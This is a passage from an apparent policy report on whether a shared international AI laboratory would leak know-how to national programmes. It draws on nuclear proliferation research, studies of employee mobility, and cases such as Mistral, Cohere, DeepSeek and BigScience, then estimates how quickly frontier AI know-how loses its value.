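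Kroenig's own data showed the opposite pattern for reactors. When he added a variable for foreign help in building a research or power reactor, it was associated with a lower risk of acquiring weapons, and the result was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. He suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working as intended, with countries giving up weapons in return for civilian technology. He was among those who replied to Fuhrmann in a published exchange, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

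Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted power reactors instead of agreements. He objected to Fuhrmann's measure because more than twenty countries in the data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, which makes a signed agreement poor evidence that a country learned anything.

From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction started weapons programmes in 0.51 per cent of the years observed, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. These rates are based on only about four cases in the first group and eleven in the second. If only reactors in operation count, the order reverses, to 0.17 per cent for countries with a reactor and 0.25 per cent for the others, and the only case in the first group is Argentina.

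Miller next controlled for wealth, industry and politics. He recorded weapons programmes a year after the reactors, to reduce the risk that a planned bomb had led to the reactor. He did not control for nuclear cooperation agreements, because a reactor might lead to a bomb partly through them, and controlling for them could have hidden that effect. None of his nine main models showed a significant link. In the model that controlled for economic and industrial capacity and used the broad definition, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by seven.

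Miller accepts that so few cases make any real effect hard to detect. His results make a very large effect unlikely, but they do not show that civilian programmes are harmless. The simple counts are also hard to dismiss. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Of the countries that pursued weapons after 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. If North Korea were counted as having had an energy programme, which Miller thinks is wrong, the gap would widen to 50 per cent against about 29 per cent.

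Miller accepts that energy programmes teach useful skills but thinks politics offsets them, because a country with reactors attracts attention and has more to lose. American intelligence underestimated the progress of weapons programmes in about 15 per cent of its assessments when the country had an energy programme, and in 52 per cent when it did not. These figures come only from declassified assessments, which may not be typical. Countries pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years if they had an energy programme and in 9 per cent if they did not. A country that depends on imported fuel or sells nuclear equipment can also lose its civilian industry by trying for a bomb. *Supply to Deny* similarly argues that research linking aid to weapons overshadows the part nuclear supply has played in preventing their spread.

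A consortium would have the same two opposed effects on its members, but the restraint Miller describes took decades of inspections, export rules and American pressure to build. A member of an AI consortium would face similar restraint only if the other members could detect a national programme early and had agreed to object.

### When help slows a programme

Montgomery goes further in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, drawing on his earlier study, *Stop Helping Me*, to argue that aid can hold a country back. He says the countries that seek help are often the least able to use it, so the help may make little or no difference. Regimes built around one ruler appear to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but to succeed less often, because they manage their programmes badly.

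Selection therefore also biases results in the opposite direction. If weak countries ask for help and strong ones manage alone, comparing them will make useful aid look ineffective. Nobody has measured which bias is larger. It probably varies, since the governments that seek help may be determined, incompetent or both.

Montgomery's main case is Khan, whom most people would choose as the best example of a successful leak. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. Pakistan had been planning a simpler, single-rotor centrifuge. Khan's machine had several rotors joined by flexible metal bellows and needed parts that Pakistani industry could not make. To adopt it, Pakistan had to switch designs and build up the foreign supply network that intelligence agencies later penetrated. R. Scott Kemp, whom Montgomery cites, estimates that Pakistan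 took six years to complete its eventual design, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines themselves.

If that is right, the designs may have done Pakistan more harm than good, and the suppliers' names were valuable partly because the designs had made suppliers necessary. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because some of the faster countries had much stronger industry. The six-year figure is also the time to a finished machine, whereas Khan dated Pakistan's first enrichment to little more than two years after his return.

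North Korea's case shows that the same source can help a better-prepared recipient more. North Korea chose a later, better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Iran recognised that its original centrifuge was poor, but could not test its first centrifuge of a new design until 2009.

An engineer leaving a shared AI laboratory could bring home a similar burden. The engineer would be most familiar with methods designed for the consortium's cluster, and a country with a tenth of the chips might do better to start from simpler methods.

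### Employees who leave multinationals

Economists who study job changes have far more cases to work with than political scientists who study nuclear weapons programmes. They often use matched employer-employee data, which link official records of people's jobs and pay to figures on each employer. This lets them follow a person from one firm to the next and see what happens at the new firm.

Ragnhild Balsvik's *Is Labor Mobility a Channel for Spillovers from Multinationals?* (2011) used such records for Norwegian manufacturing in the 1990s. She found that workers with experience at a multinational contributed 20 to 25 per cent more to the productivity of a local plant than colleagues without it. In a plant of 100 people, ten such workers would raise output by about 2 to 2.5 per cent with the same number of staff and machines. Their extra pay was smaller than their extra contribution, so their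 new employers gained more than they paid for.

Multinationals may hire better people, who would have done well anywhere. Balsvik allowed for lasting, unrecorded differences between workers, and the result remained. It is harder to rule out that plants already improving attract ambitious staff, in which case some of the improvement came before the new staff arrived.

Jennifer Poole's *Knowledge Transfers from Multinational to Domestic Firms* (2013) avoided part of this problem by using Brazilian records to track the wages of existing staff when a domestic employer hired somebody from a multinational. Their wages rose, which suggests that they had learned something from the newcomer. The effect was larger when the newcomer was highly skilled, and also when the existing colleague was. Firm growth alone would not obviously explain these differences by skill, though it might lead an employer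 to raise wages and hire from multinationals at the same time.

Poole's result is one of the most direct measurements of absorptive capacity made with ordinary wage data. Like the Norwegian study, it indicates that workers carry know-how from large firms to other firms, and that the typical gain is modest. Neither study covers frontier technology. A multinational's former employee in Brazil may know how to run a warehouse or schedule a production line, which is useful, but the new employer could usually have learned it elsewhere.

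For AI, there is better data on who changes employer than on what the new employer gains. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in its *State of Talent Report* for 2025 that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. At these rates, a consortium that paid and treated its staff as OpenAI did would lose about a third of each intake within two years. Its losses could be lower if members lent staff who had secure jobs at home, or much higher if the loans were short. SignalFire's figures also mostly describe moves between rich laboratories that already knew how to train frontier models, rather than moves that create a new national programme.

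### Firms that former employees founded

Steven Klepper studied employees who leave to start a competitor. His *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital of the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2007) traced the origins of the 725 firms that entered American car-making between 1895 and 1966. About one in five had founders who came from another car maker. These spinoffs survived longer than most other new firms, and those whose founders came from the most successful car makers did best.

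Klepper argues that Detroit became the centre of the industry because a few good early firms there, including Olds, produced many good descendants. The founders of these new firms had often left their employers after those in control refused to make a different car or run the firm differently. William Durant founded Chevrolet after he lost control of General Motors, then used Chevrolet to win General Motors back, somewhat as Britain used its bomb programme to rejoin the Americans.

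In *Entry by Spinoffs* (2005), Klepper and Sally Sleeper similarly found that new American laser firms tended to begin with lasers close to those their founders had worked on. This suggests that people who leave a firm take specific knowledge of a product with them, not just general competence. Collins had found the same when he followed one kind of laser from laboratory to laboratory.

Klepper comes closer than the other economists to counting new programmes, and his results are less reassuring for a consortium than a 2 per cent gain in output. A successful shared project would be a good parent for spin-offs, and its members are very likely to disagree. But talented people also seek out successful firms, so part of the spin-offs' success may reflect who joined the parent. The early car makers also had investors, machine shops and parts suppliers nearby. Someone who leaves a laboratory in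 one country to start a national programme in another has to find or build these again.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

Firms often try to stop this with non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. It is hard to tell whether these agreements work, because firms use them where they most fear losing people. A legal change in Michigan made their effect easier to study. The state had long refused to enforce non-competes, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the law against them, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform of competition rules. Employees suddenly faced a restriction that neither they nor their employers had asked for.

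In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors before and after Michigan began enforcing non-compete agreements. Compared with inventors in states that still refused to enforce them, Michigan inventors became about 8 per cent less likely to change employer. Those who specialised in a narrow technical field became about 16 per cent less likely to do so.

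After Michigan began enforcing non-compete agreements, 92 inventors changed firms for every 100 who would otherwise have done so, and among specialists about 84 did. Patents show a move only when an inventor files at both firms, so the records miss moves by people who stopped inventing or went into management. The design is the best in either literature because the legislature changed the rule for reasons unrelated to who wanted to leave, so selection is unlikely to explain the result. Changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy, could have explained it, but Marx and his colleagues allowed for those.

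Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming later found in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015) that after 1985 more inventors left Michigan for states where courts did not enforce non-competes, and that the best inventors were especially likely to go. If a consortium adopted a similar non-compete rule, most of the specialists would still move, but the rule could reduce leaks to members that enforce it and increase leaks to countries that do not.

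### Research consortia in Japan

In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998), Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied government-sponsored consortia in which competing firms did research together. Japan had many of these from the 1960s onwards, and foreign rivals gave them much of the credit for the country's success in electronics. Branstetter and Sakakibara found that firms that frequently took part spent more on their own research and got more patents for what they spent. They attributed part of this to knowledge passing between members.

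The member firms increased their own spending once they could share the work, although a government might expect them to do less alone. If states behaved in the same way, a shared laboratory would stimulate research at home rather than replace it.

Their second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), compared the consortia with one another. Consortia got the best results when they did basic research and their members had much to learn from each other but did not compete closely in the market. This fits the theory of learning races. It also raises a problem for AI, because the members with the most to teach often have AI companies of their own to protect.

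Selection is a problem here too, because the government and the firms chose who took part, and a firm about to expand its research had a reason to join. Following the same firms over several years controls for lasting differences between them, but not for a change of plan that led a firm both to join and to patent more.

### Agreements, productivity and new programmes

The clearest finding common to both literatures is that the recipient's own capability matters. In Kroenig's data, industrial capacity raised the risk of acquiring weapons about thirtyfold, far more than foreign help did, and Poole found that skilled workplaces gained more from newcomers. Both literatures also suggest that specific knowledge matters more than general training. In Kroenig's analysis, help with enrichment or reprocessing had a large effect, while help with reactors had no effect or a negative one, and Michigan's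 new rule reduced job moves by specialists more than by other inventors. Fuhrmann's finding on the training of scientists is the main evidence against the greater importance of specific knowledge.

Neither group of studies measures how a shared project contributes to a later national one. Most of the nuclear studies count agreements, reactors or transfers of equipment, and none counts people. An agreement that trained 500 engineers can therefore count the same as one that led to no practical cooperation. The studies of firms follow people, but they mostly measure what those people add to an existing plant or laboratory. Even the founders Klepper studied needed the backing of only a few investors. A national programme needs a government that wants it and will fund it for years, and wage records and patents don't show whether one exists.

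A better study would start from the staff lists of several shared projects and follow everyone on them for twenty years, including those who went home and did something else. It would also need an accident like Michigan's, or a lottery, to decide who took part. A laboratory with more qualified applicants than posts could draw lots among them, and the later careers of those who lost would show what the winners might have done without the training.

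## AI researchers who left large laboratories to found national firms

AI papers list their authors, often grouped by task, so a study of this kind can use them as rough staff lists. Anyone can then look for the same names on later papers from other employers. No shared project at the AI frontier is old enough to trace this way, but researchers have left Google and Meta to found firms in France, Canada, Japan and Britain, and some of these firms have become national champions.

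### Mistral's first model

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In McKinsey's interview *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mensch said he had worked on language models at Google DeepMind for two and a half years. According to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*, his projects there included Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Lample and Lacroix came from Meta, where they had helped build the company's first Llama model.

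Mistral dates its founding to April 2023, its first employee to 5 June and its first model, Mistral 7B, to 27 September. Mensch says the team took four months to produce the model, which is right counting from the first employee. École Polytechnique, where Mensch and Lample studied, says the firm started in February, which would make the time to the first model about seven months (École Polytechnique, 2023).

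Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mistral 7B* that their small model matched or beat a Llama 2 model nearly twice its size on every kind of task they tried. It scored 60.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4 per cent six months earlier, so the founders had built a competitive small model within months but were still far behind the frontier.

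Four of the paper's eighteen authors had also co-written the first Llama paper, and two had co-written the Chinchilla paper. Three more had been major contributors to BLOOM, which an international research collaboration trained in 2022. So at least half the team had worked on a large language model before. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did most of the work.

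Business Insider counted only three of Llama's fourteen original authors still at Meta, and found the losses most visible at Mistral, a rival set up in Paris. Two of Mistral's three founders, Lample and Lacroix, had done their doctorates at the American company's Paris laboratory, although McKinsey's interview describes the founders as returning to France from Silicon Valley.

Investors gave Mistral €105 million in June 2023, before it had a model. Four later rounds listed by its law firm, Orrick (2026), bring the total to about €5.8 billion. That is roughly $6.7 billion at the September 2026 exchange rate, or about what Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training run to cost in 2028. Mistral's finance chief expected annual recurring revenue to reach $1 billion before 2027, according to Landauro and Howcroft's Reuters report, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation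 in funding round*. Reuters put Anthropic's valuation at nearly forty times Mistral's.

Public support for Mistral began with computing. Jiang and colleagues thank the operators of Leonardo, a publicly funded supercomputer in Italy, for resources and help. Public investors came later. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the backers of the latest round. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, explains that the round's leaders included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has roughly €5 billion and was set up by the European Commission so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. South Korea's Samsung also led the round, so even a national champion can rely heavily on foreign investors.

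In the nuclear cases, a government usually had to want the technology before anyone could build it. Mistral needed only private investors who believed in the team, and the French government could wait to see whether the model worked. Trained AI researchers can therefore find a sponsor much more easily than bomb designers could, at least while investors are this enthusiastic.

### Four other firms

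| Firm | Where the founders had worked | Founded | First language models | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha, Germany | Apple, Deloitte | 2019 | 2021–22 | Two to three years |
| Cohere, Canada | Google | 2019 | 2021 | About two years |
| Mistral, France | Google DeepMind, Meta | 2023 | September 2023 | Four to seven months |
| Sakana AI, Japan | Google, Stability AI | 2023 | March 2024 | About eight months |

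Aidan Gomez was an intern at Google when he helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. He founded Cohere in Toronto with Nick Frosst, who had worked at Google's laboratory there, and Ivan Zhang. Llion Jones, who also co-wrote the paper, founded Sakana AI in Tokyo with David Ha, also formerly of Google, and Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat. Jones is Welsh, so his case shows that a country can gain a national firm from a foreign researcher.

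Sakana's eight months are not comparable with Mistral's four to seven, because Sakana did not train its first language models from scratch. It used an automated search to combine models that others had already released. The three models it combined to make its Japanese mathematics model were all derived from Mistral 7B. Know-how from DeepMind and Meta thus reached Tokyo through a model that Mistral, in Paris, had released for anyone to download. The Japanese government gave Sakana computing time under a programme for domestic AI developers, and investors had put more than $350 million into the company by the end of 2025.

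Aleph Alpha is the only firm in the table without a founder from Google or Meta. Jonas Andrulis had managed AI research at Apple, and Samuel Weinbach came from the consultancy Deloitte. École Polytechnique reported in 2023 that the firm had raised €500 million, while Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, gives about $126 million of venture capital. Much of the larger sum was research funding and promised orders. According to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, the firm earned less than €1 million in 2023 and has since moved from frontier models to software that fits AI into customers' systems.

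Aleph Alpha's founding date may explain why it fell behind better than its founding team's lack of experience in training large language models. Both firms founded in 2019 took years and both founded in 2023 took months, regardless of who founded them. By 2023 there were good public tools, published training methods and investors who had seen ChatGPT.

Ineffable Intelligence is too young to include in the table. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left the company and became a director of Ineffable in January 2026. By April the firm had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that four former DeepMind colleagues had joined Silver, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Silver plans to rely on reinforcement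 learning, his speciality, which fits Klepper and Sleeper's finding that people who leave to start laser firms begin close to what they already know.

DeepMind began as a London company, and Google bought it in 2014. Silver took his knowledge from this American-owned laboratory to a British firm in the same city.

These firms can all hire good people, but none has a model among the world's best. Sean Mullin, a former adviser in the Canadian prime minister's office, told Forster (2026, *Canada's place at the AI frontier*) that China and the United States are "in a league of their own" and that there was a good argument for putting Canada and France in the next tier. Experienced founders can get a country into that tier quickly, but it is much less clear that they can take it further without far more computing power.

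### Cohere and Aleph Alpha join up

On 16 September 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed an agreement for the merger they had announced in April. The merged company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre at Aleph Alpha's present base in Heidelberg. Cohere expects it to have more than 1,000 employees and says Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, will become chief operating officer. The deal still needed regulatory approval when they signed.

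Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, plans to invest €500 million in Cohere and will supply computing power. Canada followed on 29 October with up to C$1.6 billion. In return, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere promised to remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030, and spend at least C$1.7 billion on additional Canadian computing infrastructure. The government will pay in stages and check progress.

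*Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that the whole funding round could reach $7 billion. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) values the company at $36 billion. If both figures are in Canadian dollars, as seems likely, Cohere is worth slightly more than Mistral. Investors had valued Cohere at US$7 billion a year earlier, so most of the increase reflects what they expect the company to do.

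Two countries that each had a national firm will now share one. Abecassis and colleagues argue that national champions are too expensive to keep separately, and the deal supports this, though the firms are joining to sell secure systems to companies and governments rather than to reach the frontier. Germany gets a headquarters and a research centre, while Canada gets an ownership stake and a promise about where the company is incorporated. Canada's terms are worth more if the two governments ever disagree.

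Engineers in Heidelberg and Toronto will learn from each other, and no treaty will govern how they use that knowledge. If the merged company later closed its German operation, Germany would still have the engineers, and Schwarz would still have its data centres. A new German firm could use both to start much faster than Aleph Alpha did in 2019. The merger would also put Aleph Alpha's research arm, which takes part in OpenEuroLLM, under a Canadian company.

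### Ross Taylor on Britain, and DeepSeek

Ross Taylor, who led the development of the scientific language model Galactica at Meta, has said that a British effort to build its own model would probably need a core team from Google DeepMind or Meta. He has first-hand experience of such work, but he is also one of the few people whose skills would be more valuable if he is right.

Mistral fits his view well. A multinational consortium would also need experienced staff at the start, so capability might first leak into it from American companies.

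Britain may soon provide a test of Taylor's claim. In June 2026 a London start-up called Cosine announced Lumen Sovereign, which it describes as the country's first sovereign frontier model. It plans to train the model on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists eleven firms that have signed memoranda to help shape it, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems. Banks and defence firms can supply money, data and customers, but they have never trained a frontier model. If Cosine succeeds without recruiting its core team from DeepMind or Meta, Taylor's claim will look too strong.

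DeepSeek shows that this pattern does not hold everywhere. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded the company in July 2023, and it released its first models that November, taking about as long as Mistral had. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that nobody who built its V2 model had come back from abroad.

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston checked this kind of claim in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) by tracing the careers of about 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had been at an American institution, most of them only briefly. Liang's statement was therefore too sweeping for the company as a whole, but DeepSeek did reach the front rank of open models with a team that had mostly trained in China.

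DeepSeek's first general language model still largely followed the design of Llama, which Meta had published. High-Flyer also had experience with machine learning in finance and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before American export controls tightened. DeepSeek is thus strong evidence that a country need not import people, but only weak evidence that it need not import knowledge. Its engineers learned from published work, as did the centrifuge builders who started from Zippe's reports.

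Taylor may still be right about Britain. China has a very large supply of researchers and many firms competing to train them. Britain has fewer, and a good share of its most experienced people work for DeepMind, so a British effort could hardly avoid recruiting from DeepMind.

### BigScience

BigScience, which trained the language model BLOOM, is the closest thing to a consortium that has built a large language model and has existed long enough to have former members. Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that hosts open models, started BigScience with language researchers in France after winning a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The paper *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered and hundreds contributed. Most took part as volunteers. BigScience had no member governments, and it released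 the model and code for anyone to use under a licence that restricted some harmful uses, so disputes between governments over secrets did not arise.

The paper names 35 major contributors. At least six of them later worked on models for a national champion or a state institute:

| Contributor | Went on to work on | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Teven Le Scao, Thomas Wang, Lucile Saulnier | Mistral's models | France |
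| Matthias Gallé | Cohere's models | Canada |
| Daniel Hesslow, Julien Launay | Falcon | United Arab Emirates |

One in six is a high rate compared with one in thirty-two in the invented five-step example. But these six people went to only three programmes, and they came from the small group at the centre of BigScience. They make up one in two hundred of everyone who registered. The true figure is higher, since others followed less visibly. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists Patrick von Platen, from BLOOM's engineering group, alongside Le Scao and Saulnier as contributors to a later Mistral model.

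Mistral had hired people who knew most of the project. The BLOOM paper lists contributors under nine headings, such as data, architecture and engineering, with Le Scao under six and Wang under five. BigScience encouraged participants to join more than one group so that they would share what they learned. This practice helps a shared project and equally helps anyone who later hires the participants. Keeping staff in separate teams would reduce this kind of leakage but would probably produce a worse model.

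Le Scao, Wang and Saulnier had all worked for Hugging Face, so one could also count them as leaving a company. But Hugging Face had never trained anything as large as BLOOM before, and it could do so only with the French computing grant and the help of many outsiders. The three therefore learned to train models at that scale through the shared project.

It is harder to say how much Mistral gained from BigScience. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and was trained on only about two words or word fragments per parameter. The Chinchilla paper, published in March 2022, the month BLOOM's training began, recommended about twenty. Mistral built a very different model, with 7 billion parameters. Its BigScience recruits knew how to keep a large training run going on hundreds of chips, but the way Mistral built its model looks much more like its founders' earlier work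 at DeepMind and Meta. Mistral would very probably still have existed without BigScience, though it might have taken a little longer.

Falcon is closer to an outsider leak. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, built the models, whereas France had paid for BLOOM's computing. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the institute's own paper, ranks the largest Falcon model among the three best language models then in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. Hesslow and Launay worked for LightOn, a French firm that was already helping the institute with an Arabic model while BLOOM was being trained. BigScience therefore did not create the connection, although it may have made the two men more useful to Abu Dhabi.

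### Finland, Switzerland and OpenEuroLLM

Finland's national effort grew more directly out of BigScience. Sampo Pyysalo and Veronika Laippala of the University of Turku had worked on BLOOM's training data. In 2023 they and their colleagues presented *FinGPT*, a family of Finnish language models trained on LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland. They made the largest one by continuing BLOOM's training with Finnish text. Le Scao and Wang were among the co-authors. Finland thus received people, advice and model weights together, and used them for something that no large company was likely to make. The models were useful for Finnish but far less capable than frontier models.

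Turku then joined OpenEuroLLM, as did LightOn, and both brought experience from an earlier shared project. A consortium's founders would presumably welcome this kind of leakage.

Switzerland's link to BigScience is looser. Its two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus models on the national supercomputer Alps. *Apertus* (2025) thanks Hugging Face's research team and many individuals, including Stella Biderman, Leandro von Werra and Loubna Ben Allal, who all contributed to BLOOM. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), on an open French model, thanks Rachel Bawden, one of BLOOM's major contributors, for helpful input. None of Lucie's eleven listed creators was among the 35.

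Acknowledgements in papers can be useful evidence of informal help, although they may refer to a year of it or a single email. Collins found that British laboratories learned to build lasers partly through telephone calls to people who had a working one. Such calls would leave no trace beyond an acknowledgement, and records of who changed employer would miss them entirely.

### Companies and consortia

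Most of these careers began in companies, and people leave companies for different reasons than they leave consortia. A researcher who leaves Meta to start a firm gives up a very high salary and often unvested shares. A scientist on loan to a consortium goes home when the loan ends, to an employer that expects to benefit. Consortia are therefore likely to send more people back to member countries than Google or Meta does. But Google and Meta were at or near the frontier when the founders left, and a consortium may never reach it.

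The list includes only firms that raised enough money for journalists to write about them. Someone who left DeepMind in 2022, failed to find investors in Madrid and took a job at a bank would not appear in these accounts. Aleph Alpha stopped competing at the frontier but is on the list because it was already well known. Investors choose teams they expect to succeed, so Mistral's speed shows what an unusually strong group can do, and a typical group of former consortium staff would take longer.

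Author lists are also becoming less useful for tracing researchers, because laboratories publish less than they used to. A person who moves from a company that names its authors to one that doesn't will seem to have left the field. Most of the moves traced here took place between 2022 and 2025, and a similar search for people who leave in 2027 may find very little.

### The pull of American firms

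Far more researchers move to American companies than leave them. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. It found that 18 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States, but 42 per cent worked there. For China the figures were 47 and 28 per cent.

The loss of AI talent has affected Canada more than most countries. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton did much of the field's foundational research, and all three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever went to the United States and co-founded OpenAI. Bengio's brother Samy, also a Montreal graduate, worked at Google and now works at Apple. Forster reports that American companies have often been the first to turn Canadian research into products. Mullin told him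 that almost every other Western country also loses talent to Silicon Valley.

Money is a large part of the reason. Forster cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put private investment in AI in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $4.3 billion in Canada. The American figure is about 66 times the Canadian one, or 8 times as much per person. The index also put China's private investment at $12.4 billion and found that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones, so private investment is a poor guide to what a country can build, though it is a better guide to where researchers can find well-paid jobs.

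Canada was in roughly the position of a consortium whose training succeeds. It produced excellent researchers for decades, but for most of that time the main beneficiary was the United States, which already had the strongest AI industry. When a trained researcher joins OpenAI or Google, the number of organisations able to build a frontier model stays the same. This is therefore the least troubling kind of leak for anyone worried about the technology spreading to more countries, though it may be the worst kind for the government that paid for the training.

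Some of the knowledge returned to Canada. Google kept a laboratory in Toronto, Frosst learned there, and Cohere recruited in the same city. But Cohere is seven years old and still a tier below the leading American companies, and Canada has now had to buy a stake to ensure it stays. The terms keep the headquarters in Canada but do not prevent engineers in Toronto from taking jobs in San Francisco.

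## How much frontier AI know-how is worth, and how fast it ages

An engineer who leaves a leading AI laboratory no longer learns what former colleagues discover, so the engineer's know-how ages as the laboratory improves its methods and other developers publish theirs. A new employer gains most if the know-how is hard to get any other way and will still be useful in a year or two.

### What papers leave out

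Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it then learns to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Much other work surrounds these stages, and when Epoch AI tried to list everything research staff at a frontier company do, it arrived at more than sixty tasks in six categories.

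Preparing training data involves deciding which web pages to keep, removing duplicates and junk, and choosing how much code and mathematics to include. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the value of this work by training small models on different combinations of the model designs and text collections that developers had published between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. They used only public data, so the experiment can't show how good the companies' private collections are. It does suggest that someone who worked on data may be more valuable to a new employer than someone who designed the model. But nobody can memorise the cleaned text, so the new employer would have to produce it again.

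Staff also remember which ideas failed, and papers rarely report those. Suppose a team tries fifty changes to find the five that help, and each trial costs the same. If someone from that team joins another and tells it which five to use, the second team saves nine tenths of the cost. Measures of the final training run's efficiency don't include this saving. Gernot Zippe helped the Americans with centrifuges in the same way.

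Keeping a large training run going also takes skill. The run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some will fail. When the error rate jumps, the team can carry on, go back to an earlier saved copy, skip the text that seems to have caused the jump, or make the model learn more slowly. A wrong choice can waste days of computing. Written procedures cover the common cases, but the rest is tacit knowledge, much like that of the laser builders and bomb designers.

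*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives figures from Kaplan's article that show the value of the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 142.5. With only slightly lower loss, o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better first stage than any of them but scored 137. Someone who left OpenAI knowing only how to build GPT-4o would not have known what produced o3's 22-point lead.

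Companies guard such details. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its competitors could use this information, though companies also keep things private for other reasons.

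### The same capability with less computing

AI researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a developer needs to reach the same capability. This usually includes gains from better data as well as better methods. If last year's methods needed 600 chips for three months and this year's need 100 for the same time, efficiency has risen sixfold.

Sixfold a year is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They turned the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score for each model, and then related the score to the computing that went into training:

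**capability = *k* × log(computing) + *b***

Here *k* is how much a model gains from more computing, and *b* is the quality of its methods and data. Estimating *k* required models of several sizes that one developer had trained in the same way, and only three generations of Meta's Llama had enough data. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same score each year with about one-sixth of the computing needed the year before (*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

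Ho and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on which Llama models they use. The first two generations give gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third gives twentyfold. They are suspicious of the third figure but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. The central estimate rises to ninefold if they follow the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

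Patel and Han's two measured factors, 12 and 3.7, multiply to about 44 over six years, or less than twofold a year. This is far below sixfold, but both results can be right. Patel and Han tested only public pretraining methods, in runs ten million times smaller than a run of 10²⁶ operations. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little or even harm in small runs but help in large ones. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains are the same at every scale because they had too little data to test this.

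Kaplan goes further, saying that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.30 of that. This is a little over half, so their data support a weaker claim than his. But Kaplan was writing a year later and could see Anthropic's records.

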